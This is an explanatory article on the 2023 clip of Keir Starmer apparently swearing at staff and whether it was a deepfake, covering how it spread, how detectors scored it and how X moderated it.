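# The fake audio of Keir Starmer abusing staff at Labour's October 2023 conference

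## The clip and the first reactions, 8 to 11 October 2023

On Sunday 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party's annual conference opened in Liverpool, an anonymous account on X (formerly Twitter) posted a 25-second recording in which a voice like that of the party's leader, Keir Starmer, swears at a member of staff. The post drew about 1.5 million views within days. Labour sources and several Conservative MPs called the recording fake, and X left it up. Many people came to see it as "the first major deepfake moment in British politics", according to Bloomberg's *Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry* (2024). A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Fact-checkers found no evidence that the recording was genuine, but nobody has published evidence of how it was made, so it remains unproven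 whether it was a deepfake.

Starmer was then leader of the opposition. Labour generally led the governing Conservatives by about 17 points in the polls, and politicians expected a general election in about a year. Starmer won it by a landslide in July 2024 and served as prime minister until July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*).

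### The two recordings

The voice in the staff clip complains about a tablet computer over loud background noise. According to the transcript in the Express's *Top Tory defends Keir Starmer over scary 'deepfake' video* (2023), the speaker reminds someone that he had already told them, calls them a moron and an idiot, says three times that he is sick of it, and orders them to shut up, swearing throughout. The other person is never heard and the speaker names no one, so reporters had nobody to contact to check the story. Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023) noted that the background held no identifiable sound either.

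Only the caption linked the outburst to Starmer and to Liverpool. It said "I have obtained audio of Keir Starmer verbally abusing his staffers at conference" and called him a "disgusting bully" who was about to become prime minister. The account used the display name El Borto and the handle @Leo_Hutz. Its owner, who has not been publicly identified, opened it in January 2023 and had already used it to post unfounded claims about Starmer. Sky News' *Deepfake audio of Sir Keir Starmer released on first day* (2023) reported that the account had under 3,000 followers, and Full Fact found around 3,600 on 11 October, so the clip may have brought in several hundred. The owner also claimed that a sound engineer had vouched for the recording, according to Alexander Martin's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* in The Record.

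The same account posted a second recording that Sunday. The caption called it "*ANOTHER* secret recording" of the Labour leader, according to a screenshot quoted in Mashishi (2024), *Starmer Liverpool audio reshared ahead of the U.K. election is likely voice-cloned*. In this Liverpool clip, a similar voice grumbles that someone outside had shouted at him that he was a Tory (Conservative). The speaker hesitates over when the same thing had happened before, asks "why do we have to have conference here every single year", and says, with an expletive, that he hates Liverpool. Full Fact's *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool* has the fullest transcript. The press gave this clip much less space than the first in October 2023, but it circulated for longer, reappearing during the 2024 election campaign and again on the eve of the 2025 conference, as Full Fact's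 *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025) recorded.

### How the staff clip spread

The Express counted more than 764,000 views when it published its story on the Sunday. By Monday afternoon the figure was close to 1.5 million, according to Politico's *Keir Starmer suffers UK politics' first deepfake moment* (2023), and on Wednesday 11 October Full Fact put it at over 1.5 million. Nearly all of these views came in little more than a day. About half came after the Express had reported Labour's denial and a Conservative MP's warning to ignore the clip. Some of those later viewers had presumably read that it was fake and wanted to hear it for themselves, but it is impossible to tell them apart from people who believed it using view counts alone.

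Copies also spread to Facebook and TikTok. TikTok users watched the two recordings thousands of times before most copies disappeared from there, while some were still circulating on X on Tuesday morning, according to The Standard's *Deepfakes warning after false video emerges of Keir Starmer at Labour conference* (2023).

Some people who shared the staff clip thought it was, or might be, real. At least one Express journalist shared it as genuine, according to Byline Times' *We've Only Seen the Tip of the Iceberg*, although the Express's own story described it as doctored. George Galloway, a former Labour MP, also promoted the clip, and the Express described him as "seemingly sucked into believing" it.

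Two left-wing blogs published articles about the recording. Skwawkbox reported that Labour had "failed to deny the authenticity" of the recording after the press office did not answer its inquiry within three hours. It also described the target of the abuse as a 16-year-old intern, a detail that is not in the words the Express transcribed. Vox Political reported that a software check, which could not rule out a human impersonator, gave a probability of more than 90 per cent that the voice was human. It conceded that it could not be sure the voice was Starmer's.

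That evening a contributor to X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system proposed a note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), that cited a Skwawkbox test of the same kind as proof that the recordings were "human and not AI". The argument continued after fact-checkers had reported. Byline Times quoted a later piece on another site, Dorset Eye, which predicted that the establishment would blame AI for anything it did not like.

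Most of the named people who shared the clip were to Starmer's left. On Sunday the Conservatives mostly told people to disregard it, though they had the most to gain from a story about a bullying Labour leader.

### Voice cloning and what it cost

People who called the clip a deepfake meant it was made by voice cloning, in which software trained on samples of a person's speech produces new speech in that voice. To make a clone, someone first collects recordings of the target, cuts out other speakers and removes background noise. Oli Buckley, then professor of cyber security at the University of East Anglia, told The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet with its own fact-checking service, that the biggest hurdle was having the patience to do this, and that a fairly convincing clone was possible even without cleaning up the recordings.

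The user then gives the sample to a program already trained on speech from many other people. The program has learned from that training how written words generally relate to speech sounds, so it uses the sample only for the features particular to one speaker, such as pitch, timbre and accent, which it reduces to a set of numbers. The user types a script, and the program generates audio that fits both the words and those numbers. Other programs work without a script and convert one person's recorded speech into another person's voice, so a performer can supply the timing and emotion.

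The last stage is ordinary sound editing. Someone making a fake can add chatter or music under the voice, which makes it seem to come from a hall and hides small faults in the synthesis. Andy McDonald, a fellow at the London College of Political Technology, told Byline Times that such background noise made flaws in audio "a lot easier to cover up" than flaws in video.

Voice cloning became cheaper because systems were trained on other voices beforehand. Full Fact quoted researchers at University College London, who found that early systems could need thousands of samples of a person's speech, whereas the newest could imitate a voice from a three-second clip. They added that someone with some expertise could train a free, open-source version within a few days. Buckley estimated that a service costing about £5 a month could make "a relatively convincing clone" from one minute of clean audio,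 which is probably closer to what a casual user would have experienced in October 2023. News India Times' *AI voice clones mimic politicians and celebrities, reshaping reality* gave a similar price, $5 a month. If the staff clip was made by cloning, the low price and limited skill required do little to narrow down who could have made it.

Politicians' voices are unusually easy to fake because so much clean audio of them is public. Starmer had given years of speeches and interviews, many of them recorded close to a microphone in a quiet room. On the Monday of the conference, Alex Davies-Jones, Labour's shadow digital minister, told a fringe meeting that recordings of parliamentary proceedings gave bad actors an "on demand" library of MPs saying "almost any word". Politico cited a YouGov survey from that May of more than 100 MPs, whose top worry about uses of AI was AI-generated content.

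### Conservative warnings and Labour's silence

Simon Clarke, a Conservative MP and former cabinet minister, posted on Sunday that "deep fake audio" of Starmer was circulating and told people to ignore it. Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, also called the recording fake and asked users not to forward it. "Deepfakes threaten our freedom," he wrote. Matt Warman, another Conservative MP, said trust in institutions had been falling for thirty years and called the clip "a new low, supercharged by AI & social media". He added that technology to verify content was essential. The Mirror's *'Deepfake' Starmer clips posted during Labour conference in democracy 'threat'* (2023) reported all three statements and said senior Tories had "ditched party lines".

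These posts mattered so much because they came from Conservatives. People would expect Labour to deny the recording whether or not it was real. The Conservatives were trailing by 17 points and had an obvious motive to say nothing and let the clip spread, so a warning from them was more likely to persuade a voter who distrusted Labour.

The politicians who called the clip fake had not said how they knew. Full Fact asked Tugendhat for the basis of his assessment and got no answer, although The Record reported that it understood a government analysis had confirmed the clip as fake. The warnings also served the government's own purposes. Clarke called the clip a reminder of why Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit, due at Bletchley Park at the start of November, was so important. Tugendhat pointed to the summit preparations and to the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a government body set up in 2022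 to counter foreign interference, but nobody had traced the clip to any source, foreign or domestic.

Labour was much slower to speak in its own name. The Express reported that party aides were at first indignant at having to deny the recording at all, but "eventually issued a categorical denial" as the view count climbed. The denial seems to have reached only some journalists. Wired's *Deepfake Audio Is a Political Nightmare* (2023), published the next day, reported that Starmer's team had yet to comment. On Tuesday The Standard reported that a party spokesman had confirmed only that Labour knew of fake videos online and would not comment further. Full Fact's *No evidence old audio clip supposedly of Keir Starmer* (2024) later stated that the party "did not officially comment" on the staff clip, though party sources had said it was fake.

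Aides probably denied the clip in unattributed briefings, without the party ever issuing a formal statement. Labour officials also privately asked X to take the clip down, without success. Labour gave no public reason for not making a statement. A statement from the leader's office might have led more people to listen to a recording that was still gaining hundreds of thousands of views a day. But the silence was awkward, because for part of Sunday the clearest on-the-record denials came from Starmer's opponents, and Skwawkbox built its story on the press office's lack of response. The only practical step the party talked about was a plan to train its campaigners to spot and flag false clips before the election.

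### The Slovak recording

Clarke's post linked the Starmer clip to "the Slovakian elections a few days ago", and nearly every news report that week made the same comparison. Two days before Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, a recording appeared on Facebook. In it, voices like those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seem to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Wired's *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) reported that Šimečka and the newspaper immediately called it fake. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation.

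The denials were hard to spread because Slovak law forbids media and politicians to make campaign announcements in the two days before the polls open, and the Slovak recording appeared in that period. Facebook put a warning label on it before the vote, but more than 100,000 people saw it there and at least 30,000 saw it on Instagram, according to an AFP fact-checker's count in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*. Others received it by chain email with a transcript attached. Starmer's defenders could answer within hours because Britain had no such restriction in force in October 2023 and the general election was still nine months away.

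Robert Fico, a former prime minister who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the Slovak election. His win is weak evidence that the deepfake recording swung the national vote, though it gave the recording that reputation. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) revisited the case a year later in *Beyond the deepfake hype* and pointed to conditions that had already made Slovak voters unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Tódová's account, which Sky News relayed from The Times, was consistent with this. She said her friends and readers could tell that the recording was a deepfake, while people who had voted for Fico's party, Smer-SD, or for the far-right Republic party thought it was real.

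## Testing whether the recording was genuine

People arguing about the staff clip often treated three questions as one: whether Starmer said the words, whether someone fabricated the recording, and whether AI made it. Someone could have fabricated the clip without AI, by impersonating Starmer or editing together real speech. It could also have been a real recording of another man, with Starmer's name put on it. Most of the tests that people ran in October 2023 looked for signs of AI, but whether AI was involved matters least to a voter wondering whether Starmer had abused a member of staff.

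### Four detector results

Developers build an audio detector by training a program to tell known real recordings from known fakes. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) trained such detectors at University College London. Their programs turn a sound wave into a two-dimensional representation, roughly a picture of its frequencies over time, and then learn which patterns go with fakes. The useful patterns are traces of the synthesis process, often too faint to hear. Many newer detectors start from a large speech model that has already learned the general structure of speech. The program gives each recording a detector score, which is how likely it is to be synthetic or manipulated, and the user decides how high the score must be to call the recording fake.

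Published scores for the staff clip varied. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, rated it 75% likely to have been manipulated. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, told The Record that the company had tested "a copy of a copy", so the file had been through transcoding, the re-encoding that happens when people copy audio between platforms. Colman also thought that the maker had added background noise to evade detection, though he said the system allowed for this. About a week later, Ahmed (2023) reported in *Political Deepfake* a score of 100% from Resemble AI's detector, which scores audio in two-second slices. Zohaib Ahmed runs Resemble, which sells voice cloning as well as detection. His post promoted the detector and did not give a figure for how often it flagged noisy recordings of real people as fake.

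Two results suggested the recording was genuine. Vox Political's software check gave a probability of over 90% that the voice was human. Mike Russell, an audio producer with more than 25 years' experience, reported the other result in a podcast for Music Radio Creative, the production company he founded. He isolated the voice in the staff clip and ran it through a detector from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which rated it only 2% likely to be manipulated.

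A high score is evidence that the audio was made with AI and is therefore fabricated, because an untouched recording of a real person should not produce one. But a human impersonator would be as likely to get a low score as Starmer losing his temper, so Vox Political's result would not have confirmed the caption even if the software was right that the voice was not AI-generated.

Russell's experiment also makes his low score weaker evidence that the recording was genuine. He cloned Starmer's voice with ElevenLabs, which needed about 30 seconds of sample audio, then added pauses, room tone and background noise until the result was nearly indistinguishable from the viral clip. ElevenLabs' detector classified the clean version as fake but the edited version as real. Full Fact's *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* (2023) quoted Russell as saying that the tool could go from "98% sure we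 made this" to "98% sure that's human" after a little noise and equalisation. If someone had edited the staff clip in the way Colman suspected, a score of 2% would be unsurprising. The words "we made this" also suggest that the tool mainly recognises ElevenLabs' own output, so it might miss a clone made with another program.

Music Radio Creative still concluded that, on balance, the clip might be real. Russell had found no AI glitches in it, and isolating the voice revealed faint traces of someone else talking. But a faker could produce the same traces by adding recorded chatter behind a cloned voice. The isolation step also raises doubt, because Russell used an Adobe tool that enhances speech. In tests for *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing detectors, one detector flagged 82% of real recordings as fake after software had enhanced them. Russell's score was low rather than high, but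 the tests show that enhancement can disturb a detector. His more useful finding was that someone with commercial tools could have made a clip this convincing in October 2023.

### Why copying and noise mislead detectors

Platforms compress audio by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that compression may remove high-frequency traces of synthesis, while echo and background sound can obscure fine irregularities in timing. Compression also leaves marks that a detector may mistake for signs of a fake. A detector given a copy of a copy can therefore miss a fake or flag a genuine recording.

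Many detectors examine only about four seconds of audio at a time, so their errors are more likely to average out over a longer recording. The staff clip contains about six segments of that length, some of which presumably contain little clear speech. The clip's short length was probably a smaller problem than the copying and the noise, since researchers often test detectors on clips of only four or five seconds.

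*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later tested detectors on audio from social media. The team collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, with more from X than from any other source. Three freely available detectors that were almost perfect on their original test data performed close to chance. The best commercial detector labelled 89% of the recordings correctly, but that figure may be too high because the team used commercial detectors to help decide which doubtful recordings were fake. Even after retraining on this material, the free detectors were about 8% less accurate on clips with background noise and 18% less accurate on clips with music.

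Other researchers report an equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. *Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on Chinese speech from four platforms. Detectors with equal error rates below 1% on laboratory recordings had rates of 17% to 46% on these clips. When some of the clips were added to the training data, the best rate fell to about 12%. The recordings most like the staff clip are in *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which collected real and fake speech of 180 public figures from seven platforms, including X. All 11 research detectors it tested had equal error rates of roughly 40% to 50%, including one that had a rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory test.

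The best systems do much better. Luong and colleagues ran a competition on more than 100,000 clips with simulated compression, noise and echo. The winning team had an equal error rate of 5.1%, compared with 42.6% for an older detector supplied for comparison. Commercial detectors have also improved quickly on clean speech. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, described an October 2026 ranking in which 13 of 28 detectors were more than 95% accurate and their own company's detector made three errors in 4,524 clips. Those clips were studio-style speech in several file formats, without the added noise and repeated copying of a viral post. A leading detector of late 2026 would probably be more reliable on the staff clip than anything available in 2023, but these results don't show how much more.

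### What a positive result is worth

The chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on both the detector's error rates and how likely the clip was to be fake before the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real clips, and that 100 of 1,000 clips are fake. It would flag 80 fakes and 180 real clips, so only 80 of the 260 flagged clips, or 31%, would be fake. The table repeats the calculation for other starting estimates.

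| Chance of a fake before the test | Fakes flagged per 1,000 clips | Real clips flagged per 1,000 clips | Chance of a fake after a flag | Chance of a fake after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 720 | 20 | 97% | 69% |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

Someone who already had good reason to think the staff clip was fake would learn little from a detector flagging it, and should still think it was probably fake if a detector did not flag it. Results from several detectors may not be independent evidence, because detectors with similar training can make the same mistake on the same noisy copy.

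Unlike the percentages in the table, Colman's 75% is a score from the company's own software. Converting it into a probability that the clip was fake requires knowing how often the software gave such scores to real speech. In Podonos' 2026 *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, Reality Defender's system flagged 53.7% of real clips as fake and missed only 3.6% of the fakes, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. At those rates, a flag would raise a 50% estimate that a clip is fake to only 64%. The company's 2023 software may have behaved quite differently, but Colman published no error rates for it with the score.

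### What listeners heard

Two experts commented on how the clip sounded. One was Glen Tarman, Full Fact's head of advocacy and policy, quoted in AIPressRoom's *An Alleged Deepfake of UK Opposition Leader Keir Starmer*, a repost of a Wired article. Tarman noticed that one phrase seemed to repeat with the same intonation, and that there were "a few glitches in the background noise". Both are signs of fabrication, but an editor pasting in the same words twice could produce them as easily as a cloning program. An angry man who says three times that he is sick of something may also use much the same tone each time. Comparing the waveforms of the repeated phrases would have been a stronger test, since people do not say a phrase in exactly the same way twice.

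Oli Buckley, the cyber security professor, told The Ferret that the emphasis fell in unexpected places and that the voice stayed "quite flat and level" while the words grew angry. This is more specific evidence of AI, because a program reading a typed script can fail to reproduce the emotion in the words, whereas an impersonator would probably act it out. But this is one listener's impression, and Russell found the same voice more convincing.

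Mai and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of how far to trust such impressions. They recruited 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. Some judged 20 clips one at a time, about half of them fake. Others heard pairs of clips of the same sentence and picked out the fake. Half of the participants heard five examples of deepfake speech beforehand, which helped only slightly. People judging single clips correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real recordings. Those who heard pairs found the fake 86% of the time, but someone who comes across a suspect clip online has no genuine version to compare it with.

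Full Fact cited the 73% figure in its report on the staff clip, but the figure is only a rough guide to how people would have judged that recording. Mai and colleagues used clean recordings of one unfamiliar woman in each language reading sentences, whereas many people in Britain knew Starmer's voice and the clip contained loud noise.

### The account's earlier claims

The account's history is better evidence than anything in the audio. On 21 August 2023, seven weeks before the conference, its owner, then posting as "UK Politics", claimed that Starmer had told the account he would support the death penalty "for the most heinous of crimes". Starmer had repeatedly opposed capital punishment and had won an award for his work on death penalty cases. Full Fact found no evidence of any such interview. When other users asked for a source, the owner replied, "We are the source", and claimed to have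 footage but no permission to post it.

The next day the account posted what looked like a photograph of a television showing the supposed comments on BBC News. The lettering in the on-screen caption was inconsistent, which suggested digital alteration. Full Fact checked the channel's broadcast from the time shown in the picture, 1.28pm on 22 August, and found the presenters discussing the growing popularity of chess.

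The owner had also written in a since-deleted post that they were "unequivocally PRO smear tactics" against people who used such tactics themselves. The Record quoted the rest of the post: "People lie about Keir Starmer? Good. And I'm one of them."

All this makes it much less likely that Starmer said the words and more likely that someone fabricated the recording. It does little to show whether they used AI. A habitual liar could still come across a real recording, but would then have had good reason to offer evidence that others could check, such as a longer extract, a time and place, or the name of the sound engineer who had supposedly vouched for it. The account's owner did not reply to Full Fact. According to The Ferret, they had also retweeted several comments suggesting that the recordings were artificial. The Ferret thought the poster had probably made the recordings as a joke at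 Starmer's expense.

### Full Fact's verdict

On 11 October Full Fact concluded that there was "no evidence that the clip is genuine". It said that AI might have generated the clip, "but we don't know that for sure", and that editing or an impersonator were also possible. It had seen analyses by several audio experts, but they led to no definite overall conclusion. In its December guide, Full Fact said more firmly that Starmer had "almost certainly not" sworn at his staff in this way. It also explained that it did not quote detection tools because "they just don't work consistently".

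The case against Starmer having said the words would hold even if every detector score were worthless, because the source had a record of making things up and there is no witness, date or longer recording. AI is a likely explanation, though not a proven one, because voice cloning was cheap and Russell came so close to reproducing the original. Chandra and colleagues, who had to sort suspicious recordings into real and fake, considered it impossible to tell a highly skilled impersonator from AI when the only other clue was that the words were implausible. When Full Fact checked the Liverpool clip again in 2025, it still considered AI, editing and impersonation possible.

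Other sources left out this caution. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio of UK Opposition Leader Circulates, Threatening Election Integrity* (2023), an entry in its AI incident database, states as fact that the audio was AI-generated and cites news coverage. Much of that coverage relied on politicians who had not explained how they knew.

### Unexplained denials and the liar's dividend

Some of Starmer's critics on the left reasonably objected that officials were asking the public to take their word that the recording was fake. Tugendhat, the security minister, never told Full Fact what his claim was based on, and nobody published the method behind the government analysis that The Record had reported. A sound analysis would be evidence that the recording was fabricated, but outsiders could not tell whether analysts had traced the original file or only run a detector like Reality Defender's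 on another copy.

The objection does not make the clip any more likely to be real. Full Fact listed the denials by Labour sources and Conservative MPs among its reasons, but even without them, the invented interview and the doctored-looking photograph would still count against the clip. The objection is stronger as a complaint about what people learn to accept from such denials.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage public figures gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake because convincing fakes exist. If detectors are unreliable, nobody can quickly disprove a politician's claim that AI made a recording. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such false denials on about 15,000 people. Politicians who dismissed a written report of a real scandal as misinformation gained support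 and did better than if they had apologised or kept quiet. The tactic worked less well against video. Audio gives people no face to check, so a denial may be easier to believe than with video.

Listeners may also be growing more suspicious of real speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people in an online game and compared them with results from a similar game in 2021. Players identified fakes about as well as before (71%, compared with 73% in 2021), but the share of real recordings they recognised as real fell from 73% to 64%. The players were volunteers and the two games used different recordings, so some of the fall may come from the choice of material. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells detectors.

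Starmer could have benefited from passing off a real recording as fake only if the staff clip was real, and the evidence is against that. But many journalists called the clip a deepfake on the word of politicians, which set a risky precedent, because someone caught by a genuine recording could ask journalists to do the same. The government may have had good reason to keep its forensic methods from forgers, but it could still have named the body that examined the file and said whether the analysts worked from the original or a copy.

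## Why X left the clip up

X had to decide what to do about the staff clip before anyone had published a serious analysis of it. The company could have deleted the post or put a warning on it, but it left it alone. On the Monday, when the clip had about 1.5 million views, Politico observed that X's ban on misleading media had "done nothing to stop the Starmer clip". The only publicly known explanation is that X could not prove the recording was fake. X's policy did allow it not to act in doubtful cases, but it also gave the company more room to act than that explanation suggests.

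### Ignored or refused

Public knowledge of Labour's requests comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg five months after the conference. According to *Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry*, X "ignored" requests from Labour officials to take the clip down, though the article's subheading describes X as "rebuffing" the party. *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election*, a June 2024 briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives X's reason for leaving the clip up. X argued that it could not prove the recording was fake, and pointed to a clause in its policy about media it cannot reliably assess. The firm did not say when X made this argument, or to whom.

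It matters whether X refused Labour's request or ignored it. If X refused and gave this reason, someone at the company had at least considered whether the recording was fake, and Labour could have replied with more evidence. If X ignored the request, perhaps nobody there examined the recording and someone came up with this reason afterwards. Both accounts could also be true, if X never answered Labour and explained itself only to journalists. Nobody has published Labour's messages or described any test that X ran on the file.

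Ignoring a removal request would have been consistent with X's behaviour at the time. Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022 and cut much of its staff, including in the communications team. Late in 2023, its press office sent Byline Times only an automated reply for the article *Elections Watchdog is 'Powerless' to Stop AI-Generated Deepfakes*. But the press office's failure to answer journalists is weak evidence of how other X staff handled a removal request from a political party.

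### The tests in X's policy

X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (April 2023) was in force that October. To break it, a post had to contain media that was significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated, or that was shared deceptively or with false context. The media also had to be likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm.

X's policy required "reason to believe" that media were fabricated, which is a lower bar than proof. It covered overdubbed and edited sound as well as AI simulations of real people, so X did not have to determine which method was used. X had fairly good reason to believe the staff clip was fabricated. The account's invented interview, its doctored-looking photograph and its owner's boast about lying about Starmer were all posted on X. X presumably also had the file as the owner first uploaded it, whereas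 Ben Colman's company had to test a copy of a copy.

The condition about false context applies even if nothing in the recording was synthetic. If the speaker was an impersonator or some other angry man, the caption misidentified him, and X's examples of false context included false claims about the identity of the people depicted. The policy exempted satire only if it caused no significant confusion about whether the media was authentic. The Ferret suspected that the account's owner meant the clip as a joke, but The Record reported that the account had insisted the recording was genuine, so the exemption would not have applied.

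Under its condition about harm, X reserved removal for media likely to cause serious harm, such as threats to someone's safety, mass violence or voter suppression, and was more likely to remove a post if the harm was immediate. The staff clip fits this poorly because it was a damaging story about a politician's temper, about nine months before polling day, and gave nobody false information about how to vote. X could, however, label posts with the potential to cause widespread confusion about a public issue, and its examples included "social and political stability". The clip comes reasonably close to that, since it appeared to feature the likely next prime minister, 1.5 million people had played it, and politicians were publicly disputing it.

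When X labelled a post, it could attach a warning, show another warning to anyone about to share the post, stop recommending it, switch off likes, replies and reposts, or link to an explanation. Under the policy, X would use several of these measures together in most cases. On the harm condition alone, the natural outcome for the staff clip was a label.

The uncertainty clause allowed X to leave the clip up without a label. It said that X "may not take action" when it was "unable to reliably determine if media have been altered or fabricated". A parallel sentence about false context was firmer, saying that if X could not reliably determine whether the context was false, it "will not label or remove the content". Together, the two sentences suggest that X could still choose to act when unsure whether a recording was fake, but not when unsure whether its caption was misleading.

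The same policy also committed X to "err toward removal in borderline cases". This commitment comes at the end of the passage on harm and applies to posts that already include misleading media. It would have helped Labour if X had accepted that the clip was fake and had been unsure only about how much harm it might do.

### The case for caution and the case against it

X had a good case for not removing the post. The complaint came from Starmer's own party, and he was likely to be prime minister within about a year. If X had removed the clip and it had turned out to be real, X would have suppressed true information about him at his party's request, and left-wing critics who already distrusted the denials would have felt vindicated. After three days' work, Full Fact found that experts could not settle whether the clip was real. Mishcon de Reya made the general point that platforms have to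 be sure content is fake before removing it, because some people dismiss genuine content as fake news.

These arguments are much weaker against labelling the clip than against removing it. A notice that nobody had verified the recording, with a link to Full Fact's article once it appeared, would have been accurate whether or not Starmer said the words. If the clip had later proved genuine, X could have removed the notice and left the recording up. X's clause did not distinguish between the two remedies, although wrongly removing a clip does far more harm than wrongly labelling it.

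The bigger problem with the clause is that it favours forgers whose fakes are hard to disprove. Features like noise and a lack of names made the staff clip hard to check, which also made the post safer under X's rule. No detector in 2023 could settle a case like this one, so a platform that waited for certainty from the audio would mostly catch clumsy fakes and those whose makers confessed.

However, X could have "reliably determined" that the clip was misleading without certainty from the audio. Full Fact based its verdict largely on the account's earlier posts, and X could have done the same. On that view, the problem was less the clause than how X applied it, and X could have put a warning on the post under its existing policy.

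### Facebook and TikTok

Copies also spread on Facebook and TikTok, so it is not clear that other platforms did better. Far fewer people seem to have heard the clip on TikTok than on X, but it started on X, so the gap does not measure how well either company moderated.

Meta, which owns Facebook, had a narrower rule than X. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) explains that Meta's policy on manipulated media applied only to video made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. An audio recording like the staff clip fell outside that policy, even if Meta could have proved that AI made it. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was ruling on a video that someone had edited to make Joe Biden appear to touch his granddaughter's chest inappropriately. It upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up, because the editor had not used AI and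 the video did not show Biden saying anything he had not said. But it called the policy "incoherent", according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024), and urged Meta to extend it to audio.

TikTok's rules were closer to X's. In late 2023 it told Byline Times that users had to disclose realistic synthetic media with a sticker or caption. It also removed misinformation that did significant harm, which it defined to include undermining public trust in governments and elections. The staff clip might have broken either rule, but the first, like X's, is hard to enforce when nobody can show that a recording is synthetic.

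TikTok has since described a way to handle that doubt. Alistair Law, its director of public policy for northern Europe, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that TikTok keeps a post out of the "For You" feed, where people spend most of their time, while fact-checkers assess it. If they cannot reach a verdict, the post stays on the platform but TikTok still does not recommend it. This approach would have slowed the staff clip's spread during the day or so in which it gained nearly all its views, without deleting a recording that might have been real. TikTok may not have worked this way in 2023, and Law gave no figures on how often checks end without a verdict.

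### No regulator could order removal

Labour had to rely on X's goodwill because no British regulator could order the company to remove the clip. Parliament had finished debating the Online Safety Bill by the time of the conference, and the bill became law later that month. It put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of making platforms protect users, especially children, from harmful content. But platforms would still write their own policies on disinformation, and Politico reported that Ofcom could only check that they followed them. That would have been little use against a policy with an uncertainty clause, because X could have told Ofcom that it was following its rules by leaving the post up.

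In 2020 a House of Lords committee, chaired by the Labour peer David Puttnam, had recommended that the bill go further and force platforms to act against content that undermined democracy, but the government did not adopt the idea. Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, called the finished bill a "missed opportunity" and said it was hard to see how it dealt with any part of misinformation. Ofcom told Politico that it would set up an advisory committee on the subject and was researching deepfakes, but that this work was at an early stage.

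The Electoral Commission had even less to do with the clip. It regulates campaign finance, and from November 2023 it enforced a rule that certain online campaign material must carry an "imprint" naming whoever published it. Campaigners did not have to disclose their use of AI, and the commission could not punish or remove misinformation. "We don't have a remit on deepfakes or the content of campaign material," a spokesperson told Byline Times. The imprint rule would not have covered the staff clip, since the account had no known link to a party or campaign. The Advertising Standards Authority does not regulate political adverts, and the government's counter-disinformation teams concentrated on foreign interference.

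It was unclear whether criminal law covered political deepfakes. Byline Times thought that new offences on malicious communications in the Online Safety Act might. But when a fake recording spread in November 2023 in which a voice like that of Sadiq Khan, London's Labour mayor, seemed to belittle Remembrance commemorations, the Metropolitan Police quickly concluded that it was not a criminal offence. In Starmer's case, police would also have had to identify the owner of an anonymous account and show that the recording was fake, which X said it could not do.

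### What X did later

X did more about doctored clips during the 2024 election campaign, at least after the BBC had found some and traced them to a group of users. The BBC was running accounts for fictional voters to see what social media companies recommended to them, and X recommended several doctored clips of politicians to one account. In one clip, Wes Streeting, Labour's shadow health secretary, seemed to mutter "silly woman" about his colleague Diane Abbott on a BBC programme. The BBC's *Labour's Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* traced such clips to a group of users who made them and then vouched for them in each other's comments. One user posed as a floor manager on the programme and, in a comment under another fake, as a "sound engineer". The owner of the account behind the Starmer clip had also cited a sound engineer, but the BBC did not connect that account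 to the group.

Several hours after the clips appeared, contributors to Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, had marked several as fake. X put a "manipulated media" warning on one clip, of the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst. X suspended the account that posted the Streeting video only after the BBC investigation, and some of the other profiles also disappeared. According to the BBC's *X takes action on deepfake network smearing UK politicians*, the reporter had contacted X more than a dozen times in the previous year about various allegations, and this was the first time it replied.

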